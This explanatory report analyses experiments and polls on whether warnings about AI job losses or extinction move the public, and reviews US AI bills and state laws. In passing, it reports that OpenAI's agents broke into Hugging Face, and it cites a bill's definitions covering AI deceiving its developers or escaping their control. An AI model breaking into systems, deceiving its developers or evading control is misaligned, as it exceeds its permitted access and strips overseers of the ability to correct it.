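In the two tests that compared them, people responded better to warnings about jobs than to warnings about extinction. Whether warnings about jobs lead people to act is much less certain. In the largest experiment on the subject, a gloomy story about automation made people more supportive of government intervention but no more willing to sign a petition.

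Five groups of researchers have run relevant tests. Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between six kinds of warning. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested rival stories about automation in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Menon and Zhang told people that advanced AI would arrive by a certain date. Most recently, the research firm Engagious played a long message to focus groups and summarised their reactions in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

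| Test | Participants | Compared jobs with extinction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 in the US | Yes | Which messages people picked |
| Social Change Lab, March 2026 | 3,467 in Britain | Yes | Willingness to act, and a real petition |
| Battiston and colleagues, October–November 2024 | 11,418 in the US, Germany and Italy | No | Views on policy, and a real petition |
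| Menon and Zhang, March 2024 | 2,440 in the US | No | Worry, and views on policy |
| Engagious, July–August 2026 | Focus groups in the US | No | Reactions to one long message |

Only the British trial both compared the two warnings and gave people something real to do.

### Picking the best and worst message

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each about jobs, children, existential risk, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages. On every screen, they picked the most and least compelling messages, a method called best–worst scaling, or MaxDiff.

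Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, for a total of 60 showings, so they saw each message about 3.3 times. The whole sample saw each message about 3,500 times. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. Someone choosing at random would pick a message as best a quarter of the time and as worst just as often, which gives a score of zero. The messages in this table are invented.

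| Message | Showings | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 20 | +0.20 |
| B | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 35 | −0.20 |

A theme's score is the average for its three messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons, and existential risk scored lowest. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

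Unlike a closed-list question, the method forces people to choose, but it doesn't measure how strongly they feel. Every screen has one winner and one loser, so the messages' scores sum to about zero whatever people think of them. Some theme would have come first and another last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act, or if none had.

Three messages on each theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Different extinction messages might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of presentation.

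Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did better than those about inequality, mental health and extinction. They were most popular with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So the test is stronger evidence against warnings about extinction than against warnings about mass death.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why talk of extinction might fail. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unreal. They also struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

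They also discuss an exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion and policy. They argue that viewers could picture such a war because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of European cities. If that is right, even a subject as frightening and large as extinction can move people, but they need something familiar to compare it with.

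### What people say will move them

In the same researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Such a person could pick the jobs message on every screen and still respond by retraining instead of writing to Congress.

People are also poor judges of what will persuade them. In a study of climate campaigns, described in LSE's *how climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But when the study tested social media advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent messages, images of floods and direct instructions did better. Clicking on an advertisement takes even less effort than signing a petition, and it would be a stretch to conclude that extinction warnings also work better than people expect. Still, a ranking of warnings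 based on which ones people pick could easily change if it were based on what they do.

Warnings about jobs might still appeal to the people most likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in five countries in June 2025, sorted them into 20 groups by their views on AI and the world, and highlighted two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, take part in protests much more often than average. They are also twice as likely as other people to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people, are keen voters and signers of petitions, but they feel their own jobs are less vulnerable and worry more about future generations.

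The researchers chose these groups partly because their members were both worried about AI and politically active, so the combination is not evidence that fear for jobs made anyone active. People in the larger group were active without much fear for their own jobs.

### A trial with a real petition

*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), a funding proposal by Social Change Lab's director, describes a plan to measure action as well as opinion. The lab would give different people information about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. It would then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaigning group.

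The lab's trial included 3,467 British adults and covered 11 harms, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Published accounts of the trial report an index of how willing people were to act after reading about each harm.

| Harm | Index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index scores each harm relative to the strongest, which is set at 100, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of readers were willing to act. Suppose reading about environmental harm made an extra ten people in 100 willing to act. If the index is proportional, reading about job loss would have persuaded about six, and reading about extinction one or two. But if environmental harm had persuaded only two people in 100, the difference between job loss and extinction would be less than one person in 100, with the same index scores.

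More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is a better measure of action than a promise, but the total combines people who read about different kinds of harm, so on its own it does not show that stories about jobs produced more signatures than stories about extinction.

Even a signature count for each harm might not show whether warnings about jobs move more people to act than warnings about extinction. If each participant read about one harm, each group had about 315 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A trial of this size could miss a smaller difference between jobs and extinction, in either direction.

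Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Fear did not predict it, which suggests that frightening people about either jobs or extinction may not mobilise them. People were also more willing to act when a harm was already happening or when they were concerned for others.

The result about anger matches what the lab already believed. In a 2025 Waging Nonviolence article, the lab listed five ingredients of successful movements and said of the first, grievances, that "the most obvious ingredient is anger". Registering a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to find only what they expect. But people were not randomly assigned to be angry. Those who readily sign petitions may also anger easily, so making others angry might not produce more signatures.

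### Who wanted which result?

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaigning agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They argue in their paper, before presenting the test, that extinction messages fail, so the ranking confirmed their thesis. They also chose the 18 messages themselves. But they want governments to prevent catastrophe, so they would have had good reason to use an extinction message that worked.

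Social Change Lab hoped to advise AI safety campaigners. In the proposal, Nadel promised to identify at least three to five concerns and ways of presenting them that increased people's intention to act, so finding that no message made much difference would have been disappointing. The lab also has links to climate activism. Its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. Because the lab found that environmental harm moves people most, researchers without such links should repeat the test. The lab has no obvious interest in whether warnings about jobs move people more than warnings about extinction.

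Battiston and colleagues are academic researchers who declare no competing interests. The ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, which published the paper, pays one of them a salary, and an Italian province helped fund the work. They have less at stake than the campaigners, and their results are the least encouraging for anyone who wants to mobilise people through fear of job loss.

### Why jobs came first in one test but not the other

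Warnings about jobs ranked above warnings about extinction in both the American and British tests. They ranked first overall in only one, and at least five differences between the tests could explain that.

The two tests compared warnings about jobs with different messages. Messages about the environment did best in Britain, but the American test in October 2025 didn't include any, so they had no chance to outperform messages about jobs there, however much Americans disliked data centres.

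The tests also used different methods. The Americans compared messages side by side, which favours subjects that already seem important. The British participants read about the harms before saying what they would do. Job loss is so familiar that reading about it may add little, while many people probably know less about the water and electricity that AI uses.

The harms also differ in what people could do about them. The British petition asked for AI regulation, and someone who fears that a data centre will drain the local reservoir can easily see how that might help. A worker who fears for her job may think she needs new skills, a stronger union or a different employer. The American focus groups suggest that many people see the problem as their own to solve.

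Blame may matter for a similar reason. If anger leads people to act, they need someone to be angry with. A data centre has an owner and an address, but people have nobody obvious to blame for a vacancy that never appears. Blaming someone for extinction is even harder, because it hasn't happened and the people who might cause it say they are trying to prevent it.

Finally, the tests took place in different countries at different times. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that rising living costs made Americans especially sensitive to threats to their jobs. In Britain, anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok. The tests differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The simplest check would be to give Americans the British reading material and petition.

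### Rival stories about automation

Battiston and colleagues tested how people respond to a politician's statement about automation and jobs. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they surveyed 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians. Some read one of three versions of an invented politician's statement, each three paragraphs long, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

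Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how the other groups differed from the control group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
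|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The warning about jobs clearly changed what people thought, and it made them 12 points more likely to mention lost jobs when they explained their view on intervention. But it did not make them more willing to sign a petition, even the one that called for protecting workers.

The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, while the pessimistic one left it about the same. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore broader than its findings. Telling people that things may turn out well seems to give some of them a reason not to act, even when it is combined with a warning. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that a warning about jobs should not come with too much reassurance, but the results don't show that warnings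 themselves put people off.

The warning may have failed to move people to act because about two-thirds of participants already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs before they read anything. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Those willing to sign a petition about jobs may have been willing before they read the statement.

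The statements also had no significant effect on how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation in the next five years. A warning about a particular occupation might have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which watching videos of AI performing the main tasks of their own job affected workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation.

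The experiment took place half a year before Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, and its statements covered factory robots as well as AI. People who have since seen employers blame AI for layoffs might react more strongly. None of the statements mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the experiment compares the effect of a jobs warning only with that of no statement or of competing accounts of what will happen to jobs.

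### What an early date changes

Menon and Zhang found that people's views on policy moved even less. UC Merced reports that the predicted dates, which ranged from 2026 to 2060, barely affected support for retraining workers, a universal basic income, limits on automation, more money for AI research or other responses. Menon and Zhang concluded that people do not "demand new policies" even when they hear that human-level AI could be a few years away.

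This seems to conflict with the 6.7-point increase in demand for intervention among people who read the pessimistic statement, but the experiments tested different messages. Menon and Zhang varied only how soon the technology would arrive, while the pessimistic statement described the damage and promised a remedy. The experiments also measured different responses, and it is easier to agree that politicians should do something than to support a particular policy. When Battiston and colleagues offered a list of policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

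Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a change of three or four points. Their result rules out a large increase in demand for new policies, but not a small one.

### From 43% willing to 3% signed

Almost 43% of all participants in the three-country experiment said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to Change.org to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

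Battiston and colleagues wanted to offer the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company did not allow it. By the end of the survey, some people had probably lost interest or wanted to collect their payment and leave. Signing also meant going to another website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that the first real signers would not worry about being identified.

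The pessimistic petition was narrowly the most popular choice in the control group, but the balanced petition won easily among everyone who actually signed.

| Petition | Share of willing people in the control group | Share of real signers |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 38% | 36% |
| Balanced | 36% | 52% |
| Optimistic | 27% | 12% |

The two columns cover different people, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement made willing signers more likely to choose the balanced petition. This explains only part of the difference. A message test that used only the first column would have ranked the wrong petition first.

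The success of the balanced petition is also hard to reconcile with the British result about anger. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again two months later, the participants associated the balanced petition with less anger and fear than any of the others. Perhaps anger leads people to look for a petition, and they then choose one that sounds reasonable. Or the emotions people report about a petition may differ from the ones that made them sign.

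Only around 340 people signed, and the researchers could track who clicked on the Change.org link but not which statement each signer had read. So even this experiment, with more than 11,000 participants, compares how the statements affected promises to sign, not actual signatures.

In Britain, more than a quarter signed a petition, about eight times the share in this experiment. This large gap probably has more to do with how the researchers presented the petitions than with what people had read about AI. If so, campaigners could gain more signatures by making it easier to sign than by switching from extinction to jobs.

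Any effects the warnings had also did not last. In the follow-up survey, the four groups no longer differed in their demand for government intervention. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had fallen in the meantime, which may have made people forget a three-paragraph statement. None of the five tests measured the effect of repeating a message for months, as real campaigns do.

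### Starting with jobs and ending with loss of control

A campaigner can use both warnings in one message. Engagious tested a message that began with jobs and ended with catastrophe. It used dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. The firm ran the first round with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

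The message started with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then described future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophes and AI threatening humans on its own, and ended by calling for rules such as testing and incident reports. In the first round, the case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The researchers noted that participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

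The full story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came out before the second round. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in, which it placed between the present problems and the future ones. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering afterward.

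This is a useful hint that order may matter, but it is weak evidence. Engagious does not report scores or the number of participants. Between rounds, the researchers also dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users of the technology did not believe about themselves, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Either change could have helped. No group heard about the break-in without hearing about jobs first, so the jobs part may have prepared people for the rest or made no difference. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and nobody in the groups had to sign or do anything afterwards.

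The improvement is still easier to attribute to the break-in than to jobs, because jobs were in the message both times. Similarly, in the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Weapons also beat extinction in the American best–worst test. People seem to take a catastrophe more seriously when they can see how it would happen, and a catastrophe that starts with a war or a break-in is easier to picture than one that starts with a list of lost jobs.

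## What laws do people worried about jobs want, and what have legislators done?

Most Americans want both help for workers and safety rules for powerful AI, but it isn't clear that the people who fear for their jobs are the ones who want the safety rules. Congress had passed neither by August 2026, and its members were still introducing jobs bills in October. But California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk, and California and Connecticut require employers to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs.

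### How each remedy affects the other problem

Some remedies help only with jobs, some help only with catastrophe, and some could touch both.

| Aimed at | Remedy | Effect on job loss | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining and income support | Softens it | None |
| Jobs | Taxes on AI or automation | Pay for support and may slow automation a little | Small, in either direction |
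| Jobs | Public shares in AI companies | Spread the profits | Could raise or lower it |
| Jobs | Layoff reports | Show where jobs are going | None |
| Catastrophe | Tests for dangerous abilities | None, unless a failed test delays a product | Find dangers before release |
| Catastrophe | Security rules | None | Make models harder to steal |
| Both | Licensing | Slows automation if regulators refuse licences | Keeps unsafe systems off the market |
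| Both | Incident reports | Help only if lost jobs count as incidents | Warn regulators of failures |
| Both | Slowing or pausing development | Delays automation that needs better models | Gives researchers time to make AI safer |

Public ownership is hard to judge. A government with shares in an AI company could vote for cautious managers, but it would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a product.

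A government pause on training more powerful AI systems would mainly protect people whose work AI can't do yet. Existing systems would stay on sale, and many employers have barely begun to use them. An insurer, for example, could still automate its claims department with last year's model.

Licensing could protect jobs only if the law let regulators consider job losses. A regulator might then refuse a licence for a system that would put a million people out of work. But it would have to predict those losses, and economists with years of payroll records can't agree on how many jobs AI has already eliminated.

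### How many people want safety rules?

In one poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI was either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the poll, in which the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than today's systems, until research had proved that doing so was safe. One alternative, "guardrails", would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including some to stop people from using them to make biological weapons and to stop the models from evading human control. Under the other, no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal acts.

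| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, since most voters preferred guardrails when guardrails were an option.

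Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found support close to the higher figure. Just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025 supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

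These people rated each approach separately, so they could support several, including contradictory ones. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. The two-thirds who backed a pause were therefore willing to accept one, but did not necessarily prefer it to other safety rules.

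The survey is more useful on how people connect jobs with AI development. Participants read a description of "expert-level AI", which could work independently as well as skilled professionals, and then judged arguments for and against building it. Of the participants, 61% said mass unemployment was a good reason not to build it, almost as many as the 64% who said the same of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. But participants had just read that AI could do the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, which would make job losses easy to imagine. A larger share, 83%, thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it.

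In the AI Policy Institute's poll, job protection appeared only in questions about data centres. One option allowed data centres near the voter's home if the AI in them was subject to guardrails. These could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and "job protections such as worker retraining or transition support". Voters preferred this option to data centres without AI rules by 73% to 6%, and to no new data centres by 47% to 38%.

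The option bundled so many protections that nobody can tell whether retraining increased its support. The institute could test this by offering half of its sample the same package without the job protections. Lower support in that half would be direct evidence that help for workers makes safety rules more popular.

Some of the institute's other wording was leading. The institute asked voters to agree or disagree that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it, and 84% agreed. Because the statement combined a claim of danger with a proposed response, someone who doubted the danger but saw no harm in precautions might well have agreed.

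### What help do people want for workers?

Americans divide their support among several remedies for job loss when pollsters list them. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults, conducted from 3 to 8 June 2026, in which people could select any of seven requests to state or federal policymakers about AI.

| Request | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
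| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

No request won a majority, while 78% of voters chose guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's poll a few days later. The institute made voters choose between guardrails and nothing, whereas people often tick only a few items on a list, so the results don't show that safety rules are twice as popular as retraining. The list also left out safety tests, licences and incident reports, so it can't show whether people who wanted retraining wanted those as well.

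Support was much higher on a broader question in a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that 80% of respondents wanted the government to start preparing workers for AI. "Preparing" could mean a training course or a monthly cheque, and the Verasight results suggest that the 80% would not agree on which.

The benefits option mentioned young workers who can't find a job, and proposed dropping the requirement to have worked and earned a certain amount first. This remedy best fits the evidence on graduates, because ordinary unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job and does little for someone who has never been hired.

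### Do people who fear for their jobs want more regulation?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adults conducted between 17 February and 20 March. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

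The Annenberg Public Policy Center's full results give both answers by age and party. The figures for worry cover everyone in each group, including people who don't work.

| Group | Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |
| Democrats | 35% | 77% |
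| Republicans | 21% | 53% |

Fear for jobs and demand for regulation go together across political parties, but the pattern across age groups is closer to the reverse. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work and the least likely to want more regulation, while people over 65, most of whom had no job, were the most likely to want it. Older people's support for regulation therefore didn't come mainly from fear for their own jobs, although some may have feared for their children's.

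The party difference is no better evidence that fear for jobs creates demand for regulation. Democrats tend to favour regulating business anyway, and in 2026 they had little confidence in how President Trump's government was doing it. A much better test would be to compare the answers of worried and unworried workers within each party and age group, which Annenberg could do because the same people answered both questions.

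The question also didn't specify a purpose for the regulation, so a translator who wants limits on automation and a biologist who fears engineered viruses could both answer "too little". People had many reasons besides work to want more regulation. When Annenberg repeated the survey in June and July, 68% answered "too little" and 58% expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years, but more expected it to harm privacy (69%) and children's safety online (61%).

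Adults under 30 were more likely than average to say that the government had done too little. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Young people, who expect AI to take jobs, may want more regulation without being keen on rules that address catastrophic risks.

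Evidence from outside the United States also points to a weak link between people's work and their support for AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. Support rose with age, education and income, but occupation made no significant difference.

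Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about displacement are broadly shared rather than concentrated in particular groups. Another explanation is that such worries have little effect on whether people want regulation. White-collar workers in Jacobs's four-country survey feared job loss more than manual workers did, so if that fear strongly increased support for regulation, support should have differed by occupation. Broad occupational categories might still hide a difference, since one group of professionals can include both programmers and dentists.

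The study also included an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants chose proposals that put safety first more often, by about 12 percentage points, and this preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally.

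That last result gives some support to the idea that a personal stake, such as a job, makes people care more about safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about personal effects in general, which could include surveillance or medical care. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so many participants may have taken "safety" at work to mean protection from an unfair algorithm rather than from catastrophe.

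### Counting jobs and paying for losses

Members of Congress put forward six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026).

The most prominent bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would only measure the problem. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced it on 5 November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results and decide which private companies also had to report.

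This would improve on Challenger's count, which depends on what employers choose to announce, and on New York's form, which leaves out jobs that disappear without a layoff. The bill would count a layoff if it was "substantially due" to AI replacing the person's work, but it doesn't define "substantially" and sets no penalty for failing to report.

It would also miss many of the jobs that graduates never get. An unfilled post counts only if someone held it during the previous quarter. A bank would have to report that it hadn't replaced a junior analyst who left, but it could stop adding ten new analyst posts without reporting anything. Growth that didn't happen accounts for almost half of the shortfall in the Stanford payroll study.

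Hawley justified the bill with numbers from Dario Amodei, an executive who had warned within the previous six months of what "could" happen. In Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley presented that warning as a projection by experts, saying that "experts project" AI could push unemployment up to 10–20% in five years.

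The Senate bill was still in the committee on health, education, labor and pensions in June 2026, according to the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* page on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. A House version of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) followed on 18 June. By then, Warner and the Republican Ted Budd had proposed a less strict bill, *To provide for voluntary disclosure by developers and users of artificial intelligence* (2026). A voluntary bill may be easier to pass, but the companies that replace the most workers have the least reason to report.

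Senator Bernie Sanders used a far larger number than Hawley's. He warned in a report released on 6 October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, about six in ten of all jobs. According to Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), his staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to read the government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. This method produced estimated job losses of 89% for fast food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers.

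Like Frey and Osborne's 47%, the figure of 100 million is an estimate of the jobs machines could do, not the jobs employers will cut.

Three days later, the sociologist Juliet Schor told the same committee that the response to AI should include a 32-hour working week, and she discussed how to share productivity gains (Schor, 2025). A shorter week could spread the remaining work among more people, but it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

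During 2026, the proposals shifted from counting jobs to funding help for people who lose them. In February, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned to tax AI companies' revenue, at rates that rise with revenue. The money would pay for retraining, including living costs and health benefits, and help state and local governments employ displaced workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Warren proposed taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use.

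In September, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill that would make the companies that profit most from AI pay for a federal fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the bill's backers, including the heads of the Teamsters and a large teachers' union, and Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

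Sanders wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies, Allwork.Space reports. Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on whether the companies paid in cash or shares. Paying in cash would leave them less to spend on data centres, which might slow development considerably. If they paid in shares, they would keep their cash, but the government would become a part-owner of companies it has to regulate.

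The last of these bills before the election, introduced by Senator Ron Wyden on 23 October 2026, dealt with unemployment benefits. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described it as one in a series of recent bills to protect workers from AI. Wyden's bill would allow up to 52 weeks of benefits, instead of up to 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

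Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so over seven million more people would have to be out of work before the longer benefits began. Amodei's scenario of 10% unemployment would trigger them, but a slow decline in junior hiring probably wouldn't. Wyden's bill would also immediately set minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers.

None of this had become law by 3 August 2026. On that date the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

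### A safety bill that counts harm to jobs

One federal bill combines the two fears. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a Department of Energy testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to include only the most powerful systems. A company that released such a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

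Officials would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by the AI to deceive its developers, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The bill therefore covers effects on work, and it also provides for yearly assessments of the threat to competition in labour markets.

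The bill would still protect workers only weakly. A test can show that a system is able to do a paralegal's tasks, but that amounts to an AI exposure score. Whether law firms then dismiss their paralegals depends on prices, clients and managers, which officials cannot test in a laboratory. The bill also offers displaced workers no money or training.

Even as policy on catastrophic risk, the bill is milder than one might expect from the fine. A company must take part in the testing and hand over its code, data and model when asked, but its model doesn't have to pass. If officials found that a model could escape its developers' control, the company could still release it. The department would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licences.

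The sponsors emphasized fear for jobs when they presented the bill. In Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said that "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" must not come second to AI, and Blumenthal spoke of threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned loss of control in those statements, although the bill defines it in seven clauses.

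Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, described the same bill differently, emphasising its tests for weaponisation and loss of control (MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The senators may have expected the public to care more about work and freedom than about losing control of AI. ARI also welcomed the jobs-data bill, and the Future of Life Institute, another safety group, later signed a labour-led letter on AI and workers that the Economic Policy Institute (2026) published.

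Including jobs in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has not visibly helped the bill. It was still in the commerce committee as of June 2026, according to wtfvote.us, and had not had a vote, so it is unclear whether the wording about labour markets attracted any support. Hawley's jobs-data bill went to a different committee, so the two bills did not compete for the same hearings.

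### The laws that passed

The two best-known American laws on catastrophic AI risk are state laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims.

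SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover job loss. A risk qualifies if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost pay does not count towards that total, so a chatbot that put 50,000 clerks out of work would not qualify.

The timing of the two laws also makes it unlikely that the job warnings of 2025 inspired them. SB 53 followed a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act's sponsors introduced it in March 2025, two months before Amodei's interview with Axios. Worry about jobs may still have made some legislators more willing to vote for any AI rule, but it didn't affect what the laws require.

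Few bills to protect jobs got through state legislatures in 2025, and governors vetoed some of those that did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. The vetoed bills included measures in California and Colorado to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles. Newsom also vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have limited how businesses automate decisions about their staff, in the same year that he signed SB 53.

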